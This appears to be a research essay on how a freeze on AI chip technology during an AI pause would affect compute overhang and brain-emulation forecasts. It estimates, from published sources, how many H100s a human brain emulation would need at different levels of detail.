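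This is the right way to judge the freeze because, without one, even a perfect ban on algorithmic research would leave price-performance improving about 54-fold in ten years and 2,900-fold in twenty. The last column of the table also shows that a chip freeze is worth much more when research is limited too, and that it keeps those limits effective for longer.

It is harder to tell whether governments could slow progress in algorithms that much. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, which would help inspectors. But unlike a new chip, which needs a factory, a new algorithm can be copied at almost no cost and run on existing chips.

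A single discovery can also undo years of enforcement. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. Suppose a research ban worked perfectly for the first ten years of a pause, and then someone made a discovery of that size. Without a freeze on chip technology, the chips needed to match a training run that takes 10^26 FLOP today would cost less than $1 million. With the freeze, they would still cost about $19 million. So the freeze would give governments some margin if another part of the pause failed.

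Regulators could also set limits that better algorithms don't loosen. Kaplan discusses a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for AI companies to agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A company that found a better algorithm would reach the same limit with less computing. However, pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns in later training, and the limit only works for companies that report their results, so inspectors would still have to look for chips to find a secret project.

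### Compute overhang

Cheaper computing also causes trouble when a pause ends. If a pause stops large training runs but not chip production, companies could accumulate far more computing power than anyone had used for training. Once the pause ended or failed, they could use it all at once, and AI might improve too fast for people to find and fix problems along the way. This is the compute overhang objection, and it's why Karnofsky and Christiano worried about pauses that didn't cover hardware.

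The jump could be large. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the world would have nearly 100 times as much capacity after a five-year pause. The computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, so developers could fit almost three years of normal growth into one step.

Sales probably wouldn't grow that fast, because a ban on large training runs would remove one of the main reasons to buy chips. If spending stayed level and only price-performance improved, the same budget would buy about seven times as much computing after five years, equal to a little over one year of normal growth. Without a pause, five more years of fivefold annual growth would multiply training compute by about 3,000, so developers would still be far behind where they might have been. The overhang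 makes progress more sudden after a pause, but it doesn't cancel the delay. Whether the delay is worth the more sudden progress depends on how much people learn during the pause, and on how much they would have learned from watching AI improve gradually.

A chip freeze addresses much of the objection. In the earlier example of a country with 1,000 H100s, ten years without a freeze raised its capacity about 42-fold, while a technology freeze held the increase to 2.4-fold. A production cap would prevent even that. Companies could order new chips when the freeze ended, but they would have to wait for factories to make them and for builders to finish the data centers. Epoch AI estimates that the largest data centers, which use a gigawatt of power, take about two years to build, so governments would have some warning.

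A freeze wouldn't stop unused algorithms from accumulating if research continued, and it wouldn't affect the chips that already exist. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s. At half its theoretical speed, it could perform the 10^24 FLOP that the treaty forbids in about 11 minutes, and 10^26 in 19 hours. Only inspecting, slowing or removing existing chips could address this, and the stock is growing fast. When sales grow 2.5-fold a year, each year's new chips have more capacity than all the chips sold before them.

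## Why did forecasts of brain emulation count on better hardware?

Forecasters of brain emulation relied on the same fall in computing costs that could undermine a pause. In 2008, enough hardware to run a detailed model of a human brain would have cost about $1,000 trillion, many times what the world produces in a year. Any forecast of human brain emulation this century therefore had to assume much cheaper computing. Researchers now see the lack of biological data as the bigger obstacle, so a chip freeze might barely slow emulation for years, but it could still prevent the last step of running a whole human brain model.

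### The 2008 roadmap

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) lists eleven levels of detail at which a computer might model a brain. In an informal poll, most participants in the May 2007 Oxford workshop that led to the roadmap thought emulation would need something between level 4, where each neuron fires or stays silent, and level 6, which adds the chemistry inside cells.

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing needed for each level by multiplying the number of parts in the brain by the operations needed to update each part and the number of updates per second. At level 5, for example, they assumed 10^15 compartments (small sections of neurons), 1,000 operations per update and 10,000 updates per second, which gives 10^22 FLOP/s. They worked out the earliest year someone could buy that much computing, once from the trend in supercomputers and once from the trend in ordinary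 computers. The table leaves out levels 1, 2 and 11, for which they gave no totals.

| Level of detail | FLOP/s for a human brain | Supercomputer trend | Ordinary computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2008 | 2023 |
| 4. Individual neurons that fire | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5. Electrical behaviour within each neuron | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6. Small molecules such as neurotransmitters | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |
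| 7. Proteins and gene activity | 10^26 | 2048 | 2093 |
| 8. States of protein complexes | 10^27 | 2052 | 2100 |
| 9. Positions of protein complexes | 10^30 | 2063 | 2119 |
| 10. Single molecules | 10^43 | 2111 | 2201 |

The supercomputer dates are extrapolated from Roadrunner, a Los Alamos machine that could run at about 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that computing power would grow tenfold every 3.7 years. Level 4 needs about a thousand times Roadrunner's computing power, and those three tenfold gains would take 11 years, which gives the date of 2019. For ordinary computers, they assumed a tenfold gain every 6.4 years.

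The roadmap describes both columns as giving the year when $1 million would buy enough computing. Recalculating the dates shows that this is true only of the column for ordinary computers. The supercomputer dates can be reproduced only by starting from the whole of Roadrunner, which cost about $100 million. Starting from $1 million's worth of the machine moves every date in that column 7.4 years later, to 2026 for level 4 and 2041 for level 5. The entries for level 4 also multiply to 10^19 FLOP/s, ten times the printed total, and using that figure would delay level 4 by another 3.7 years.

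Sandberg and Bostrom didn't think errors of this size mattered much. They reasoned that if an emulation needed ten times as much computing as they estimated, people would have to wait only about five more years. Under a chip freeze, that emulation would instead cost about ten times as much as expected for as long as the freeze lasted.

Chips have since followed the slower trend much more closely. In 2025, $1 million bought about 38 H100s at $26,000 each, with a combined 2.6 × 10^15 FLOP/s for general arithmetic. The roadmap's formula for ordinary computers gives 1.6 × 10^15 for that year, while its supercomputer formula gives 4 × 10^17, about 150 times what the chips provide. Even at their much higher speed for multiplying grids of 16-bit numbers, the chips reach only about a tenth of the supercomputer figure. This comparison ignores inflation and the cost of a computer's other parts, but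 neither could explain a 150-fold gap. If the slower trend continued, $1 million would buy enough computing for level 4 in 2042 and for level 5 in 2068.

In the roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom also expected demand for consumer products and supercomputers to fund continued growth in computing power, whether or not anyone was working on emulation. Brain scanning, by contrast, depended on research grants. They thought that if the growth in computing power ended, the likely causes would be market changes, such as weaker demand or more expensive factories. They still named computing power and funding for large scanning facilities as the factors most likely to hold emulation back.

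### A forecast with probabilities

Six years later, *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) replaced the single dates with a range of possible outcomes. The model generates 100,000 random scenarios. For each one, it draws a level of detail, usually close to level 5, and a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion. It also draws a future path for the price of computing and the dates when brain scanning becomes good enough and when neuroscientists can turn a scan into a working model. Emulation arrives when hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready.

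Half of the successful scenarios produce an emulation by 2064, and the middle half fall between 2053 and 2080. Hardware is the last part to arrive in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. In 20% of scenarios, emulation never arrives because computing never becomes cheap enough.

Sandberg also tried other assumptions about hardware while leaving the rest of the model alone:

| Assumed path of computing prices | Median arrival, if it arrives | Middle half of arrivals | Hardware never good enough |
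|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement levels off, main data | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% |
| Improvement levels off, older data | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% |
| Steady improvement without limit | 2115 | 2101–2129 | Never happens |

Changing only the hardware assumption moves the median by up to 56 years, twice the width of the range containing the middle half of the main forecast's dates. Surprisingly, the version in which computing improves forever gives the latest dates, because its curve follows the slow average of many decades, while the main version's curve reflects the faster progress after 2000. Sandberg warns that the results largely combine his own guesses, and that his estimates for neuroscience rest on especially little evidence.

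An earlier version of the model assumed that computing costs would approach a permanent minimum by about 2040. In *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, the economist Robin Hanson objected that he saw no good reason to assume a floor so soon. A technology freeze would deliberately create such a floor before 2040.

The floor would be far too high for most of Sandberg's scenarios. His largest budget, $1 billion, would buy about 38,500 H100s at the 2025 price, which together could perform 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s of general arithmetic. That would be enough for level 4 but nearly 4,000 times too little for level 5. The shortfall would be about 260-fold using the H100's 16-bit figure, if a brain model could make full use of 16-bit arithmetic. A mouse has about 0.1% as many synapses as a human, so a level 5 emulation of a mouse would need about four times the general arithmetic that $1 billion buys. On these figures,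 researchers with frozen hardware could make a lot of progress on emulating animals but still be unable to emulate humans.

A freeze could also make the arrival of emulation less sudden. In the model, when neuroscience is the last requirement to be met, computing has often become so cheap that $1 million can immediately run a great many human emulations, sometimes billions. Sandberg expects this to cause a dramatic economic shift. If hardware is the last requirement, the first human emulations are expensive and few, and emulations of smaller animals give people years of warning. This more gradual arrival is an advantage of scarce computing for anyone who worries about emulations as well as AI.

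### Would slower chips let AI come first?

In *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that slowing chip progress would make emulation less likely to arrive before AI that people design from scratch. Emulation needs somewhere between 10^18 and 10^43 FLOP/s, going by the roadmap, and the rest is fairly straightforward engineering. Designed AI might need far less computing power, because it could use efficient algorithms that evolution never found. Better hardware therefore helps emulation more than it helps designed AI, which benefits mainly from better algorithms.

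Gwern had a different purpose from today's pause advocates. Some people consider emulations dangerous and want designed AI to come first, so they would welcome slower chips. For people who hope emulation will arrive before superintelligent AI, the same argument counts against a chip freeze. Gwern didn't recommend slowing chips either, noting that more expensive computing would hurt poor countries and that delaying economic growth causes deaths.

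If all chip research stopped, manufacturers could still make existing production more efficient, but Gwern expected prices to level off quickly, much as they would under a technology freeze. Progress might stall even without regulation. A leading chip factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010, and Gwern thought the cost could pass $100 billion in the 2020s or 2030s, before computers reached many of the roadmap's levels.

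AI has turned out to need a great deal of hardware too, which weakens the argument but doesn't refute it. At recent rates, better chips account for roughly 18–27% of the yearly fall in the cost of training an AI to a given level, and better algorithms for the rest. A technology freeze would remove only the chips' contribution. The roadmap made the deliberately cautious assumption that brain models would not become more efficient, in which case a freeze would remove all of emulation's progress in computing. But Sandberg and Bostrom noted that if researchers found models whose computing demands grew more slowly than the size of the brain, computing power might stop being a limit.

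The race between emulation and superintelligent AI also has to be close for a change in chip speed to matter much. If emulation has only a 5% chance of coming first, slower chips can reduce that chance by at most five percentage points.

Gwern's argument fails for a different reason if the pause works. Gwern assumed that AI researchers would keep finding better algorithms while hardware stood still, but some proposals would stop AI research as well. Gwern recognised that slowing both might postpone everything without changing the order. A successful pause would stop progress towards superintelligence while emulation research continued. Emulation can then come first even if it is slow, as long as it can run on the available hardware before the pause ends.

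A chip freeze might even improve emulation's chances. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a human emulation needs 40 years of research, and that an AI pause would last 15 years if chips kept getting cheaper but 50 years under a freeze. Emulation could then come first only with the freeze, and only if today's chips were good enough to run it. If AI research continued in secret, the race would resume and Gwern's argument would apply again.

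### Bostrom's case against faster hardware

Nick Bostrom discusses both hardware and emulation in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading guide by Katja Grace, he concludes that faster hardware progress is probably bad overall. It brings AI sooner, lets developers succeed by brute force with less understanding of what they are building, and helps small projects, which may care less about safety, compete.

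Bostrom thinks society may already have enough hardware for much of what helps people communicate and make decisions together. Kenzi Amodei, whose views Grace includes, finds this plausible but points out that people could have said the same about almost any technology in the past and been wrong. Someone in the 1960s, for example, might well have thought the world had enough computing. Brain emulation is one use that looks unimportant until hardware makes it possible.

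Bostrom would not necessarily regret losing emulation. He thinks studying the brain to copy it might first produce "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without reproducing anyone's values. Even successful emulation might only postpone the danger from superintelligent AI, which people or emulations could still build afterwards. He sees a stronger case for promoting emulation if humans seem unlikely to work out by themselves how to control AI, and if emulation and AI would otherwise arrive at about the same time.

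Many pause advocates share the first of these beliefs. A long pause would also make the second less important, since it would delay AI. So someone could accept Bostrom's reasons for slowing hardware and still want emulation enough to worry about how a freeze would affect it.

### Data becomes the main obstacle

When gwern posted *Slowing Moore's Law* to the forum Hacker News in 2013, a reader objected that the essay confused the computing needed to run an emulation with the imaging needed to scan a brain. The reader has turned out to be largely right. Sandberg and Bostrom judged that the computers of 2008 could already simulate the brains of snails, ants and fruit flies. Eighteen years later, nobody has a complete emulation of any of them, so a lack of computing power can't have been what held these projects back.

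In their 2025 report, Zanichelli and colleagues name a lack of experimental data as the main obstacle to emulation. The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, which relies mainly on that report, divides the problem into scanning and "functionalization", or learning how the scanned parts behave, and leaves out computing. The 2008 roadmap had also mentioned the lack of data, noting that biologists lacked detailed recordings of neurons' electrical behavior even for the roundworm, whose wiring they already knew.

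Zanichelli and colleagues do expect hardware to limit emulations of mammals, but through memory and the connections between chips rather than arithmetic. Earlier forecasters expected processing to lag behind memory. In the roadmap, $1 million would buy enough memory for level 5 in 2019, at least 14 years before it would buy enough processing. Sandberg left memory out of his model because he thought it would very likely be ready many years earlier.

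With AI chips, memory has become a larger problem than arithmetic at level 4. The roadmap's figures call for 8,000 terabytes of memory. It would take 100,000 H100s to hold that much in high-bandwidth memory, but only about 15,000 to do the arithmetic. Cheaper kinds of memory could also hold the model, but the data would take longer to reach the chips. At level 5, arithmetic would still be the larger problem, because the FLOP/s needed rise 10,000-fold while the memory needed hardly rises.

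Sandberg and Bostrom foresaw trouble with moving data. They found that the amount of memory a dollar could buy was growing tenfold every 4.8 years, while access times took 18.9 years to improve by the same factor. Updating everything in memory would therefore take longer and longer unless engineers spread the model over more processors, which would then have to exchange more signals. Their roadmap describes a 2006 simulation of 22 million neurons and 11 billion synapses on an IBM supercomputer, which took 99 minutes to simulate one second of activity. Its speed rose in proportion to the number of processors up to 4,096, but at 8,192 it had an overhead of 23%.

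A freeze on memory and chip-to-chip connections could therefore matter more for emulation than a freeze on processors. Its effect would probably come late, because if a human emulation is still a few decades away, much of that time would be spent collecting data, which doesn't require better chips.

A pause would also change the reasons for building emulations. Schons took up the subject mainly hoping to make AI safer by giving AI models thought and behaviour taken directly from human brains. AI has since developed so quickly that Schons is less certain of this and now puts more weight on other benefits, such as finding new drugs and materials. A decades-long pause could give the original plan enough time, if the finished emulation could run on chips no better than today's.

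## Could a human brain emulation run on the chips that exist today?

A human brain emulation could probably run on today's chips if a fairly simple model of each neuron is good enough, but nobody knows yet how much detail is needed. An emulation that divides every neuron into five compartments would need roughly 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, at most about 0.1% of the world's AI chips, and could in principle run at about human speed. Its main limit would be memory. If an emulation must also include the chemistry inside cells, all the world's AI chips together would be thousands of times too slow.

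### Counting the operations

In their 2025 report, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale model needs about 10^19 FLOP/s and 1–3 petabytes of memory (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes). The simpler of their two reference models treats each neuron as a single point. The more detailed one divides each neuron into five compartments with their own electrical currents, and its synapses weaken or strengthen for a few seconds after heavy use. Neither model can form long-term memories.

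The detailed model moves forward in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 steps per second. Each step takes about 345 operations per neuron and 8 per synapse. For a whole human brain in real time, that gives:

- 86 billion neurons × 345 operations × 10,000 steps = 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s
- 170 trillion synapses × 8 operations × 10,000 steps = 1.36 × 10^19 FLOP/s

The total is about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, and synapses account for 98% of it. They also take up nearly all the memory. At 16 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses need 2.7 petabytes.

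The number of synapses is uncertain. *On the path toward brain-scale simulations* (Wang and Aimone, 2024) calls 10^15 a conservative estimate, which is almost six times as many. If that is right, the computing and memory needed would rise almost sixfold.

Zanichelli and colleagues compare the computing needs of the detailed model with the capacity of Colossus, xAI's cluster of 100,000 H100s, which can theoretically do about 10^20 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. That would be enough to run seven emulations at once, but it relies on circuits that multiply large grids of numbers. Brain models can make little use of those circuits because each neuron connects to only a few thousand scattered others. In general 32-bit arithmetic, Colossus can do about 6.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, about half of what one emulation needs. Running one in real time would take about 209,000 H100s for the arithmetic alone.

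Moving the data would take many more chips. About 34,000 H100s could hold the model in their high-bandwidth memory, but reading every synapse would take 24 milliseconds per step, and real time allows only 0.1 milliseconds. The emulation would therefore run about 240 times slower than a living brain. Running it in real time this way would take about 8 million H100s.

### Skipping most of the work

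The LessWrong memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) explains how to reduce these numbers. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the appendices that contain the arithmetic, so the steps need checking.

The memo first adds long-term learning, without which an emulation might behave plausibly only for seconds or minutes. Most lasting changes in synapses happen slowly and take little computation. Tracking the calcium at each synapse, which helps determine whether the synapse strengthens or weakens, takes much more. The memo's central estimate is that learning doubles the arithmetic, though a finer treatment of calcium could raise it fivefold. Each synapse also needs about 32 bytes of memory instead of 16.

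Event-driven simulation saves the most computation. A clock-driven simulation updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, but a typical neuron in the cortex fires only one to five times a second. Nearly all the updates therefore calculate how a synapse recovers between signals. This recovery follows a known curve, so an event-driven program can wait until the next signal and then calculate the synapse's current state directly. Each of these updates takes about 100 operations, so a synapse that receives one signal per second needs about 100 operations a second instead of 80,000.

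Neurons don't benefit, because their voltages change constantly. The total therefore falls about 44-fold rather than 800-fold. Sending signals between chips adds overhead, so the memo uses a saving of 25-fold, with a range of 10 to 50. This is the least certain number in the calculation, because the benchmarks behind it cover only networks on a single chip.

Communication between processors is hard because the messages are small. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a human-sized network on a much larger machine, the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. Messages between its processors averaged 357 bytes, while network links work best with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. Sent one at a time, messages that small would use only about 4% of a link's capacity. Feng and colleagues bundled the messages and sent many of them early, while the processors were busy with other work. The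 whole program then ran 59% to 262% faster than with standard methods.

Storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 doubles the speed of the arithmetic and cuts memory use by about a third. The program could also delete the weakest synapses (pruning). The memo suggests that deleting the weakest 50–90% might be possible, because a brain has many weak synapses and a few strong ones. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works properly after pruning, and an emulation of a particular person might lose some of that person's memories.

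The table follows the memo's steps. The chip counts are recalculated from its figures.

| Step | H100s for arithmetic | Memory needed | H100s for memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed model, clock-driven | 209,000 | 2.7 petabytes | 34,000 |
| Add long-term learning | 450,000 | 5.4 petabytes | 68,000 |
| Switch to event-driven updates | 18,000 | 5.4 petabytes | 68,000 |
| Use 16-bit numbers | 9,000 | 3.6 petabytes | 45,000 |
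| Prune weak synapses | 9,000 or fewer | 1–2 petabytes | 12,500–25,000 |

The memo estimates that the arithmetic would take about 5,000 chips after the switch to 16-bit numbers, but the table gives 9,000. The memo seems to count the benefit of 16-bit numbers twice, because it halves the number of operations and then divides by the H100's doubled speed. The discrepancy doesn't affect the memo's conclusion, because the emulation needs even more chips just to hold its data.

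The memo's final range is 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, with a central estimate of 20,000. This range is rounded down, and the memo's memory figures give about 12,500 to 45,000. If the data used for learning has to stay at 32 bits, the number without pruning rises to about 56,000. With 10^15 synapses instead of 170 trillion, the number would be over 260,000 even at 16 bits.

### Why memory sets the limit

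Event-driven simulation saves arithmetic because most synapses are idle at any moment. But the computer still has to store an idle synapse's strength and connections, since a signal could arrive at any time.

Running the emulation more slowly doesn't help much either, because the program still has to store every synapse. At a tenth of real time, it needs a tenth of the arithmetic per second but just as much memory. A research group with 2,000 H100s couldn't run the memo's central version of the emulation even at that speed, because only about a tenth of it would fit in the chips' fast memory.

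The group could keep the rest in ordinary computer memory, which is cheaper but slower. Each of LineShine's 22,680 nodes, or individual computers, has 64 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and 512 gigabytes of ordinary memory. About 10,600 of these nodes would have enough ordinary memory for all 5.4 petabytes of the emulation with learning, even without the savings from 16-bit numbers or pruning. So a machine that could hold a five-compartment human emulation already exists, although it would probably run the emulation well below normal speed.

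Existing software makes the memo's memory estimate believable. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) ran a network with 2.59 trillion individually stored synapses on 1,024 Nvidia A100 chips, the generation before the H100. Each chip had 64 gigabytes of memory and held 2.53 billion synapses, so each synapse took at most about 25 bytes. At that rate, 170 trillion synapses would need up to 4.3 petabytes, or the memory of about 54,000 H100s, which is above the memo's range but close to it.

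At $26,000 each, 20,000 H100s would cost about $520 million, not counting buildings, networks or other parts. Renting them at the memo's price of $2 per chip-hour would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the 15 million H100-equivalents need more than 10 gigawatts of power. At that rate, 20,000 would need at least 13 megawatts.

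The supply of high-bandwidth memory is also the bottleneck in making AI hardware, according to *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026). Emulation would therefore compete with AI for this scarce memory, while leaving much of each chip's arithmetic capacity unused.

### How fast could an emulation think?

In the memo's design, every chip must finish one step before any can start the next. If the emulation runs in real time, each chip has 100 microseconds per step. At ten times real time it would have 10 microseconds, and at a hundred times it would have 1 microsecond.

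With 20,000 chips, each chip simulates about 4.3 million neurons. Updating them once takes about 1.5 billion operations, which an H100 can do in about 11 microseconds at 16-bit precision. The emulation therefore can't run at ten times real time, even if everything else takes no time. At five times real time, each chip would have about 9 microseconds left for synapses and communication, so the memo treats that speed as roughly the maximum. If the neurons' voltages needed 32-bit precision, updating them would take 22 microseconds, and even five times real time would be too fast.

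Adding chips would help up to a point, because each would have fewer neurons to update. But messages also take time to travel. On LineShine, a message takes about 1.07 microseconds to make one hop through the network, which is more than the time available for each step at a hundred times real time. The limit isn't quite as strict as the memo suggests, because signals in a real brain also take time to travel. In Feng and colleagues' model, the average signal had about 76 steps to reach its destination, so most messages didn't have to arrive before the next step.

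Memory traffic would probably slow the emulation further. According to the memo, each signal moves about 64 bytes to and from memory, and scattered reads and writes reach only 10–30% of a chip's full bandwidth. If neurons fire once a second on average, those figures limit the memo's central version to about one to three times real time. At three firings a second, it would barely reach real time at best. The memo's speed estimate of "up to five times" doesn't include this limit, so it looks optimistic.

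An emulation on today's chips could therefore think at about the speed of the person it copies, if the software were very good, but it couldn't do a century's thinking in a year. Getting more work done would require running more copies, each using about 20,000 chips. The limited speed would also hinder medical research. Wang and Aimone point out that many brain disorders develop over weeks or months, so scientists would ideally simulate them much faster than they happen.

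### What supercomputers have run so far

No computer has run anything like the five-compartment model at human scale. The largest simulations either use much simpler neurons or cover much smaller brains.

*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes a Fudan University model with 86 billion single-point neurons, about as many neurons as a human brain has, and 47.8 trillion synapses. It ran on 14,012 graphics chips, each with 16 gigabytes of memory. Simulating one second of brain activity took 65 seconds when neurons fired about 7 times a second, and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times a second. The run time less than doubled when the firing rate more than quadrupled, so a large part of it must have gone to work that doesn't depend on how often neurons fire.

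The model also omits learning and the delays between neurons. Its neurons receive at most about 1,000 inputs on average, while real ones may receive 10,000. Its time steps are 1 millisecond long, ten times as long as those in the detailed reference model. Compared with much finer steps, they produced errors of about 5% in the neurons' voltages after one second, and the errors tended to grow. Lu and colleagues considered this acceptable for matching brain scans taken every 0.8 seconds, but it would be a serious problem for an emulation meant to run for years.

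Golosio and colleagues note that the Fudan model doesn't store individual synapses. This fits with the chips' total memory of about 224 terabytes, which is less than 5 bytes per synapse.

The newest human-scale run, on LineShine in September 2026, also avoids storing synapses. Feng and colleagues simulated 86 billion single-point neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes. They generated the connections from a random formula, so the computer could regenerate a neuron's connections each time it fired instead of looking them up. In a smaller test, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 21.8% of the normal amount. They give no slowdown figure for the run. They also left out long-term learning, because biologists don't yet know enough to set its rules across a whole brain.

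An emulation couldn't use this trick, because no short formula could reproduce the wiring of a particular person's brain. Regenerating connections also takes time, as two runs of the same model of a macaque monkey's visual cortex suggest. NVIDIA's *Researchers Demo ‘Almost-Unlimited Size’ Brain Simulations Using GPUs* describes a run at the University of Sussex that regenerated all 24.2 billion synapses on a single graphics chip and took about eight minutes per simulated second. Golosio and colleagues stored the synapses on 32 chips and took 15 seconds per simulated second. The single chip was about 30 times slower, so regeneration saved memory but little total computing.

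The largest network that Golosio's team ran had 230 million neurons. To estimate how much memory larger networks would need, the team had four chips each build their share of an imaginary larger network, without simulating any activity. The team includes researchers from Jülich, a German research centre that hosts the JUPITER supercomputer. Futurism reported that the team had shown that a network the size of the human cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, could run on JUPITER, but this was an extrapolation.

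The most biologically detailed large simulation covers a mouse's cortex. According to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025), researchers in Japan and at the Allen Institute used Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, to simulate almost 10 million neurons in 86 connected regions, with hundreds of compartments per neuron. The model ran up to 32 times slower than real time and did not include learning. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that a macaque's whole brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on the same machine. If the time grew in proportion to the number of neurons, simulating each second of the monkey's brain activity would take almost six hours.

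| Model | Hardware | Neurons | Synapses | Time per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain, Lu and colleagues | 14,012 graphics chips | 86 billion, single-point | 47.8 trillion | 65–119 seconds |
| Human brain, Feng and colleagues | 18,432 LineShine nodes | 86 billion, single-point | 100 trillion | Not given |
| Macaque visual cortex, stored synapses | 32 graphics chips | 4.1 million, single-point | 24.2 billion | 15 seconds |
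| Macaque visual cortex, regenerated synapses | 1 graphics chip | 4.1 million, single-point | 24.2 billion | About 8 minutes |
| Mouse cortex | 145,728 Fugaku nodes | 9 million, hundreds of compartments | 26 billion | Up to 32 seconds |

These programs used very little of their machines' theoretical power. Feng and colleagues' run sustained 24.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, about 1% of its nodes' peak speed. The mouse cortex run reached an estimated 7.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, less than 2% of Fugaku's speed on standard tests. If the memo's emulation used 20,000 H100s this inefficiently, it would run roughly 10 to 40 times slower than real time. Better software, which people could still write during a chip freeze, could close much of that gap, but nobody has yet run a human-scale emulation in real time.

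### How many AI chips does the world have?

Epoch AI's January 2026 count of 15 million H100-equivalents, based on sales by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, is out of date. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports average growth of about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Extending the January count at these rates gives about 36 to 45 million H100-equivalents in early December 2026. The memo's forecast of 40 million for the end of the year is near the middle of this range.

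This is a count of chips sold, so it includes some that have since worn out. The chips are also spread very unevenly across countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

If all 40 million H100-equivalents were actual H100s, they could do about 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP/s of general arithmetic and hold 3.2 exabytes (3,200 petabytes) in fast memory. A five-compartment emulation would need 20,000 chips, so all of them could run 2,000 such emulations, and 1% of them could run 20. The real numbers would differ somewhat, because H100-equivalents don't measure memory or general arithmetic.

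### Where existing hardware fails

The next table compares the world's stock of AI chips with the requirements of each level of detail in Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap. It generously assumes that every chip works on brain emulation at full speed and that communication takes no time.

| Level of detail | FLOP/s for one human brain | What all the world's AI chips could do |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2.7 million brains in real time |
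| 4. Individual neurons that fire | 10^18 | 2,700 brains in real time |
| 5. Electrical behaviour within each neuron | 10^22 | One brain, 3.7 times slower than real time |
| 6. Small molecules such as neurotransmitters | 10^25 | One second of activity in about an hour |
| 7. Proteins and gene activity | 10^26 | One second in about 10 hours |
| 8. States of protein complexes | 10^27 | One second in about 4 days |
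| 9. Positions of protein complexes | 10^30 | One second in about 12 years |
| 10. Single molecules | 10^43 | One second in over 100 trillion years |

At level 4, the chips could hold only about 400 brains in memory, using the roadmap's figure of 8 petabytes per brain. That is still far more than a research programme would need.

Existing hardware starts to fall short at level 5, though the exact point depends on how the model represents each neuron. Like the roadmap's level 5, the 2025 report's detailed model covers electrical behaviour within neurons, but it needs about 700 times less computing. The roadmap's estimate uses about 11,600 compartments per neuron, while the newer model uses five. Zanichelli and colleagues cite evidence that two to five compartments are enough for many purposes, but warn that a highly detailed model might need hundreds.

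Neurons in the mouse cortex simulation had hundreds of compartments, and each took about 2.6 × 10^10 operations per simulated second, if the reported speed and slowdown describe the same run. That is around 7,500 times as many as a neuron in the five-compartment model. The extra compartments alone can't explain such a large difference, so estimates based on counting the operations in a model's equations may be much too low for detailed neurons. At the mouse model's rate, 86 billion neurons would need about 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or 80% of the world's stock of chips running at full efficiency. At the efficiency the program achieved on Fugaku, the whole stock would run one human brain about 50 times slower than real time.

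That probably overstates the compute needed, because about 69 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are much smaller and simpler than neurons in the cortex. The 16 billion neurons in the cortex would need about 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s, or 16% of the stock, which is still more chips than any research project could expect to get.

Today's chips can't run a Level 6 emulation of a human brain in real time, which would require about 3,700 times the world's present stock of chips. Running it more slowly on the entire present stock wouldn't be much use either, since one day of the emulated person's life would take about ten years.

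### How much detail is enough?

Most participants in the roadmap's workshop expected emulation to need somewhere between levels 4 and 6. The world already has enough chips for hundreds of emulations at level 4, but not enough for one at level 6.

According to the memo, signaling between neurons is probably fairly robust. People who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak, and simple neuron models reproduce firing patterns well where scientists can check them against recordings. The rules for long-term learning look much more sensitive. Antidepressants change how people process emotions, and poor sleep disrupts memory, both through chemistry that levels 4 and 5 leave out. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might start out like the original person and then drift, much as someone's personality can change after years of taking a drug.

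The emulation may not have to simulate this chemistry directly. If biologists can summarise its effects in simple rules, a level 5 model could use those rules with little extra computation. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a similar approach at the finest level, which simulates individual atoms. Those simulations usually cover only billionths of a second or less, so researchers would use them to study parts of neurons, then build what they learn into simpler models.

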